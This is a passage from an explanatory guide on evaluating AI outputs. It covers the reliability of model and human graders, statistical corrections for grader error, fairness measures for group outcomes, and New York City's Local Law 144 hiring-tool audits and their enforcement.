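A program can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but a medical summary or a story can be worded in many acceptable ways, and counting the words it shares with a reference answer penalises good answers. Most tests of open-ended output therefore depend on a grader, either a person or a second language model, to judge each output. The grader's mistakes become part of the reported rate of hallucination or bias.

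### Setting up a model grader

The assessor starts by writing instructions that define a failure and cover borderline cases. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends keeping the scale for rating harmful content as simple as possible, because people struggle to apply fine distinctions consistently. With a pass-or-fail scale, the assessor can also calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity directly.

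A grader's accuracy also depends on whether it sees the source documents. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three model graders the same claims with and without the sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. The graders scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better grader did not make up for a missing source.

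In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its documents did not contain the answer. In three separate runs, a grader that was given only this reply found nothing wrong. When the grader was also given the documents, it pointed to a passage with a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

A reference answer helps when a question has one right answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, a grader with reference answers agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. For news summaries, which can be good in many ways, Kumar and colleagues found that giving a grader the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

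A model grader can give different verdicts on the same output, so assessors often run it several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

In the last step, calibration, people label a sample of the outputs, and the assessor compares the grader's verdicts with those labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The sample should not include examples the assessor used to improve the grader's instructions, since the grader would probably do better on those than on new ones.

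### Agreement with experts on facts

Raw agreement can look impressive when most outputs are sound, because a grader that passes everything will usually be right. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

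Model graders can match this modest standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared the model Gemma-4-31B with physicians on 29,511 judgements about whether an AI answer met a medical criterion. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.70 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.67 for the physicians against each other.

Agreement can be higher on narrower questions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested whether AI-written clinical summaries contained particular facts. A jury of ten models had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians for one summarising system and 0.75 for another. A single physician had a kappa of 0.67 on the first system's summaries. The 95% confidence intervals for the jury (0.66 to 0.92) and the physician (0.49 to 0.83) overlap considerably, so the study supports using the jury in place of one physician but doesn't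 establish that the jury is better.

*AppellateGen* (2026) found a weaker result. Four legal experts reviewed AI-written appeal judgments in 50 cases. The grader's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 on whether the verdict was right, but at only 0.45 on factual consistency, the quality most relevant to hallucination.

Some graders do well because they have the easier task of finding known errors. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) listed the false statements in AI-written biographies of himself, then asked five models to find those statements in the texts. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. This method can save time when many models repeat known errors, but it cannot find errors that are not on the list.

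### Agreement on biased content

Three studies compared how models and people grade social bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) looked for stereotypes, and *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) examined how stories divide status and leading roles between men and women. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) covered social bias in longer conversations.

| Study | Human labels | People with each other | Grader with people |
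|---|---|---|---|
| *Redirected, Not Removed* | Two of the authors, 150 responses | Kappa 0.83–0.90 | Kappa 0.76–0.82 |
| *From Individuals to Interactions* | Four people, 100 stories | Kappa 0.68–0.71 | 69–86% accuracy |
| *DyMT-ESB* | Several people, by majority vote | 74% agreement | 79% agreement |

The rows use different measures, so they don't rank the graders. In the last row, the grader agrees with people more than people agree with each other, but this comparison favours the grader because it is matched against a majority vote, which cancels some individual mistakes and is easier to match than one person's opinion.

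Average agreement also doesn't show where the errors are. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, across four datasets, three models disagreed with human annotators most on texts where the annotators disagreed with each other. An automated grader may therefore be reliable on blatant stereotypes but much less reliable on the borderline cases where an assessor most needs help.

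### Preferences and shared errors

Model graders tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this preference. Revealing the models' names reduced the average gap by 0.09 positions.

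Part of the gap is a side effect of ranking, because a grader that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight models favored their own answers equally, each would move its own answer up by about 1.07 positions, and this side effect would account for the remaining 0.15.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A model that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. The paper proposes checking whether the model chooses its own wrong answers more often than it chooses similar wrong answers from an equally capable model. The medical study avoids part of this problem by comparing rankings of the same answer, but its standard is other models' judgments, which may also be wrong.

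Length also affects grades. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues which found that model graders may favour AI-written medical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the grader could tell who wrote it. In one experiment, long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. Length can also affect grades when models use detailed criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models favoured their own output more strongly when it was longer, in both medical and coding tests.

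Small changes to the instructions can also affect a grader's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer by numbering the source sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint. Changing the grader can have a larger effect. When *MeditronFO* regraded a model that OpenAI had tested on HealthBench, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on one part of the benchmark but higher on two others, so a fixed adjustment would not make the two sets of scores comparable.

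A common precaution is to use graders from different developers. If the main grader in *JHealthBench-L* comes from the same developer as a tested model, the benchmark also reports that model's rank under a second grader. This helps less if the graders make the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of grading panels, cites evidence that models favour other models that function similarly. If the tested model and the grader learned the same false date, the grader will probably accept it unless it can see a reliable source.

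### Human graders

Experts disagree often enough to limit the reliability of any test that depends on their judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the grading criterion for 15.8%. The rest was specific to the case or random. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although these faults explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

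Strictness may matter more among other raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend Rasch models, which estimate the quality of each output and the severity of each rater together. For a rater deciding whether a conversation is unsafe, the simplest version is:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = harmfulness of the conversation + severity of the rater

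Here *p* is the chance that the rater marks the conversation unsafe. If harmfulness and severity are both 0, *p* is 50%. A rater with a severity of 1 would mark the same conversation unsafe 73% of the time.

In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences in how severely people rated can't arise from some of them having seen worse conversations. The researchers flagged 19 raters as unreliable, and removing them leaves 104 raters and 36,400 ratings.

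The large number of ratings is misleading for comparing groups of raters. The smallest racial or ethnic group had only 16 members, even before unreliable raters were removed, so a few unusually strict people could make the whole group look severe. Rating more conversations would measure those 16 people better but would not make them more representative. An analysis that treats the 36,400 ratings as independent will overstate the certainty of any group difference. Severity is also not necessarily an error, since members of one group may recognise a harm that others miss. Correcting for their severity would then remove useful information.

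The 19 flagged raters are 15% of the total, which suggests that careless work is common enough to check for. Rating 350 conversations is also tiring, and the number of flagged raters does not show whether the cause was fatigue, carelessness or misunderstanding. An assessor can test for fatigue by repeating some early items near the end of a session and comparing the ratings.

Fluent writing can mislead people as well as models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human examiners found that, on average, 72% of the factual content was correct but less than 40% of the legal reasoning was. A model grader's marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks. The examiners worried that the answers' professional style would lead inexperienced lawyers to accept serious errors.

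People may also defer to a model's verdict. In *DyMT-ESB*, annotators saw the model grader's label and explanation before reviewing the cases in which they had disagreed with it. They reviewed no other cases, so agreement could hardly have fallen. It rose from 79% to 97%, and the paper warns against treating 97% as independent agreement. The annotators may have noticed real mistakes, or a plausible explanation may have persuaded them.

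To tell these apart, an assessor can include some wrong model verdicts and some cases with known answers, like the hidden claims in the DeepFact study. In ordinary grading, people should record their own verdict before they see the model's.

### Correcting a measured rate

If an assessor knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the failure rate it reports. The flagged outputs consist of real failures that the grader caught and sound outputs that it flagged by mistake:

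flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of outputs, the estimated true failure rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. When failures are rare, this estimate depends heavily on specificity.

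| Specificity, with 80% sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 12.8% |
| 95% | 9.3% |
| 92% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 88% | 0% |

If specificity is 90%, false alarms account for most of the flags. Below 88%, the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that the measured specificity is wrong for these outputs or that chance has distorted the figures. Sensitivity has less effect. With 95% specificity, raising it from 70% to 90% lowers the estimate only from 10.8% to 8.2%.

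These differences matter because calibration samples are often small. If a grader passes 190 of 200 sound outputs, its specificity is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Even if every other figure is exact, the true rate of faulty outputs could be from about 5.6% to 12.8%.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a model to grade GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, but it marked 37.9% of answers wrong, while the humans marked 28.0% wrong. It caught about 97% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) but accepted only 85% of the correct ones (its specificity), partly because it rejected correct answers that lacked detail. Applying the formula to 37.9% gives 28.0%, but this result is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same answers, so it does not show how well the correction would work on new ones.

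### Why calibration does not always transfer

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if failures become more or less common, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both may change if the outputs change. A grader that catches a wrong date in a short answer may miss it in a long report, and errors that researchers plant may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same grader performed very differently on two models' answers to the same biology questions. He measured performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is the denominator of the correction formula, and it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. As a grader, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large, a grader from another company, also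 did much worse on the Gemma answers, so a shared developer cannot be the whole explanation.

A small denominator magnifies every calibration error. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models made the more accurate one appear less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct result. An assessor who compares two models should therefore calibrate the grader on answers from each model.

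### Combining human and machine labels

Correcting a model grader's estimate with human labels does not always make it more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for correction to do so. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

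Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two kinds of label directly. The grader marks every output, people label a random sample, and the assessor uses the difference between them to adjust the machine rate:

estimated rate = machine rate on all outputs + (human rate − machine rate on the sample)

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 52 (13%), while people find 41 failures (10.25%). The estimated failure rate for the 10,000 outputs is then 12% + (10.25% − 13%), or 9.25%.

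A later version, PPI++, gives the machine labels a weight, λ, which the assessor chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (machine rate on all outputs − machine rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the machine's grades. If the grader in this example caught 33 of the 41 failures and raised 19 false alarms, the best weight would be about 0.59.

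| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.25% | ±3.0 points |
| Original method | 9.25% | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 9.7% | ±2.2 points |

The last estimate is about as precise as one from 700 human labels alone. With a very poor grader, the best weight would be close to 0 and the machine labels would add almost nothing.

The human sample must represent the outputs under test. If people label mainly suspicious outputs, failures will be too common in the sample and the estimate can be wrong, unless the assessor adjusts for the way the sample was chosen. Both this method and the correction formula assume the human labels are correct. If people miss the same subtle errors as the grader, neither method will reveal them. It is therefore worth having at least two people label each sampled output independently, and reporting how often they disagree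 alongside the estimated rate.

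## Comparing outcomes between groups

Graders can find bias in a single output when it contains a stereotype. Unequal treatment is harder to see because one rejected application seldom shows whether the system rejects women more often than men, so a parity test needs many decisions.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The assessor has to choose which decision to examine, which groups to compare and which measure to use. For a hiring tool, the decision might be an invitation to interview or a score above a cut-off. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex and race. The assessor then calculates the measure for each group and compares the results.

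The simplest measure is the selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number considered. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

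The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, under which enforcement agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The tool in the example just passes, but if it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail. Gerchick and colleagues stress that the four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

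The ratio takes no account of the number of people, so a low ratio may be due to chance. A common check is to calculate

*z* = difference between the two rates ÷ √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *r* is the selection rate for both groups together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce so large a gap in either direction less than 5% of the time. In the example, *r* is 45% and *z* is 0.10 ÷ 0.0704, or 1.42. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so the result is not significant.

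| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 14.2 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| 4 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The same rates among 10,000 men and 10,000 women give a *z* of 14.2, which rules out chance for practical purposes. With samples of that size, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.96. When a tool selects very few people, a difference of two people can halve the ratio. An assessor should therefore report both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and *z*, which measures the strength of the evidence that the gap is not due to chance.

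The men who applied may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may have marked women down, and neither figure shows which explains the gap. A perturbation test, which changes only one detail of an application, can help distinguish between these explanations.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men (10% versus 2%). Some tools also select people for something they would rather avoid, which is why Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's plagiarism detector out of their analysis of impact ratios.

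### Equal error rates and calibration

A selection rate does not show whether the decisions were right. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whom its system flags as likely to default. The system's false positive rate is the share it flags among applicants who would repay, and its false negative rate is the share it misses among those who would default. The standard of equal error rates requires each rate to be the same for every group.

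A different standard is calibration, which requires every risk score to roughly match the actual rate of the outcome in each group. For example, in each group, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk of default should go on to default. If a system only flags people and gives no score, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the same share of flags is correct in each group.

The system in the table meets some of these standards and fails others. Each group has 1,000 people, but 50% of group A would default, compared with 30% of group B.

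| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged, would default | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged, would repay | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 = 13% |
| Approved | 50% | 70% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of defaulters in each. But it refuses 30% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 13% of those in group B. It also fails the four-fifths rule, because group A's impact ratio for approvals is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71, which is below 0.8.

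Better programming could not make all of these figures equal while the system still makes mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share who would default. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. Correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, and the false ones all fall on the 1 − *p* who would repay. Therefore

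FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This rearranges the formula for a detector's precision. With a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3. At a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate must be 30%. At a base rate of 0.3, the first factor is 0.43, so the false positive rate must be 13%.

The bank could make the error rates equal by flagging more people in group B, until it flagged 30% of those who would repay. It would then flag 420 people in group B, of whom 210 would default, so its flags would be right 50% of the time in group B and 70% in group A. The error rates and the share of correct flags can both be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the flags are never wrong.

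Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing which applicants would have defaulted or done the job poorly. Lenders see repayment only from the people they lend to, and employers see the work only of the people they hire, so error rates for rejected applicants are often guesses.

### Which measure to prefer

The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates became widely known through COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct.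 By ProPublica's measure, about 51% of all the Black defendants and 39% of all the white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score with similar precision for both groups has unequal error rates.

Supporters of equal error rates care about who is harmed by the mistakes. Equal precision across races does not help a defendant who is wrongly predicted to reoffend. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a less demanding version called equal opportunity, which requires only that people who deserve a good outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group.

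Corbett-Davies and Goel object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. A judge who applied one threshold to perfectly calibrated scores could still produce unequal error rates, and equalising them could require a stricter threshold for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour applying the same threshold to everyone, using the best available estimate of risk. But they warn that calibration alone does not prevent discrimination. If a bank ignored applicants' incomes and scored them only by neighbourhood, the scores might be calibrated for each race, yet the bank would refuse reliable borrowers in poor areas.

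An assessor can check whether selection rates are equal without knowing whether any decision was right. This is useful when the only available ground truth is suspect, such as performance ratings from prejudiced managers. But a tool can pass this check without being fair to individuals. For example, it could choose the best-qualified men and pick the same share of women at random.

An assessor choosing a measure can sensibly start with the quality of the ground truth. In a test of face recognition, the assessor knows who each person is, so error rates are reliable and directly relevant to someone whom the system locks out. In hiring, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, so selection rates may be all that an assessor can calculate with confidence. In both cases, it is better to choose the measure before seeing the results. Gerchick and colleagues describe the risk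 of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most favourable results.

### What New York City requires

In July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 began requiring parity tests for some hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems. The law therefore offers a rare chance to see how these tests work outside research papers.

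New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants (the scoring rate). The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

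An invented example in the DCWP rule shows why the combined groups matter. A tool screens the CVs of 2,571 people. The impact ratio for women is 0.98, and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. But the group has only 17 women, of whom the tool selects seven, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate.

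The auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If there are 14 groups and some are small, the highest rate may be partly due to luck, which lowers the ratios of all the other groups.

The law leaves a good deal out:

- **A pass mark.** An employer can keep using a tool whatever its impact ratios. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices, but a bad result is not on the list. Other discrimination laws still apply.
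- **Other groups.** The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy.
- **Accuracy.** Nobody has to check whether the tool predicts performance in the job, or whether its errors fall more heavily on one group.
- **The employer's own cut-off.** Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. The audit would not show it.

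The law also applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another that uses the same tool differently does not. Employers must tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the rule does not require them to offer one.

### What the published audits contain

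Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. At least one ratio was above 1 in 54% of the audits. The city's definition divides by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, and the auditors must have divided by another group's rate. DCI Consulting Group carried out most of these audits, and it explains in its reports that the way it combined the data sometimes led it to use a group other than the most selected one for comparison.

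The larger problems lay in the data behind the ratios.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants decline to give their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to count these people but leaves them out of the impact ratios.

Leaving out people whose sex is unknown can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. It also selects 10 of 40 people whose sex is unknown. The table shows what the true ratio would be under different assumptions about those 40.

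| Who the 40 people were | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in an audit | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.90 |
| 20 women and 20 men, with 5 of each selected | 50 of 120 (42%) | 55 of 120 (46%) | 0.91 |
| All women | 55 of 140 (39%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.79 |
| The 30 rejected were women, the 10 selected men | 45 of 130 (35%) | 60 of 110 (55%) | 0.63 |
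| The 30 rejected were men, the 10 selected women | 55 of 110 (50%) | 50 of 130 (38%) | 0.77 |

If all 40 were women, the tool would fail the four-fifths rule. In the last row, it fails because it selects too few men. The published ratio of 0.90 is consistent with every row, although the two most extreme are unlikely.

Gerchick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the real audits. For each group, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it and calculated the limits of its selection rate:

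selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

They then divided both limits by the published rate of the most selected group. For the lower limit, they assumed that the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, since audits do not have to report how many it selected. For the women in the example, the limits are 45 ÷ 140 and 85 ÷ 140, so the impact ratio is between 0.64 and 1.21.

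In the real audits that reported how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That limit assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show for how many of the published ratios a breach of the four-fifths rule can't be ruled out, not how many tools disadvantage a group.

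Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for applicants whose sex is unknown, which would be a simple improvement. If that rate is close to everyone else's, the missing data are less worrying. In the example it is 25%, about half the rate for people of known sex, so the auditor should find out why.

### Pooled data and invented applicants

An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. DCWP lets an employer rely on such an audit if the employer contributed its own data to the audit or has never used the tool. Combining data gives a larger sample, but employers may set different cut-offs and attract different applicants, so the combined ratio may not match any single employer's ratio. The two employers in the table use the same tool.

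| Effect of pooling | Employer X selects | Employer Y selects | Pooled impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides two gaps | 60 of 100 men, 30 of 100 women | 30 of 100 men, 60 of 100 women | 1.0 |
| Creates a false gap | 150 of 300 men, 50 of 100 women | 10 of 100 men, 30 of 300 women | 0.5 |

In the top row, each employer has a ratio of 0.5, but the gaps are in opposite directions and cancel out when pooled. In the bottom row, each employer selects men and women at equal rates. The pooled ratio is low only because most of the women applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone.

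Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools made by HireVue appeared to share some results. This may be because the audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows. But a job applicant who reads JetBlue's report may learn little about outcomes for JetBlue's own applicants.

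If an employer has too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the rule lets the auditor use "test data", meaning any data that did not come from using the tool on real candidates. The rule does not specify how many candidates are enough. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports and real data in 75%; the rest did not make the source clear. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores show only chance differences between groups, even if the tool is biased against real applicants. Impact ratios from test data are informative only if the data resembles the people the tool will be used to assess.

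Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Audits that nobody can find

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job applicant's point of view. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers about anything they might have missed.

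| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Others may have posted a report where the students could not find it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

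The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of manual or low-paid workers.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. That share can't be compared directly with the 53% of audits in which Gerchick and colleagues later found a low ratio, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one is low. Their study also covered many more audits.

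Both sets of figures may be too favourable, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

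Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors for a companion study. Some said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said they struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the law was vague enough to let dishonest firms choose favourable data. These are recollections from people who sell audits, and nobody can check them against the unpublished reports, but they fit the pattern in the published ones.

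### Enforcement and the city's reply

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

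The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 17 are individual issues, so one company may account for several, and nobody has established that all of them broke the law. If they all did, and the department's one finding was among them, its review detected at most 6% of the violations.

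The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. Even a perfect review would therefore have missed the larger problem of employers that should have published an audit and had not.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance if most calls are misdirected and applicants cannot tell when a tool has assessed them. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it did not commit to finding out why complaints are so rare, searching systematically for unreported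 violations, or investigating all the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

### Changes in 2026

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could make Local Law 144 more important. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

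New York City has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). None of these steps sets a minimum impact ratio or changes how auditors treat people whose sex or race is unknown.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers to measure any gap in outcomes between groups but does not itself require them to close it.

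## Testing for bias by changing personal details and by standard question sets

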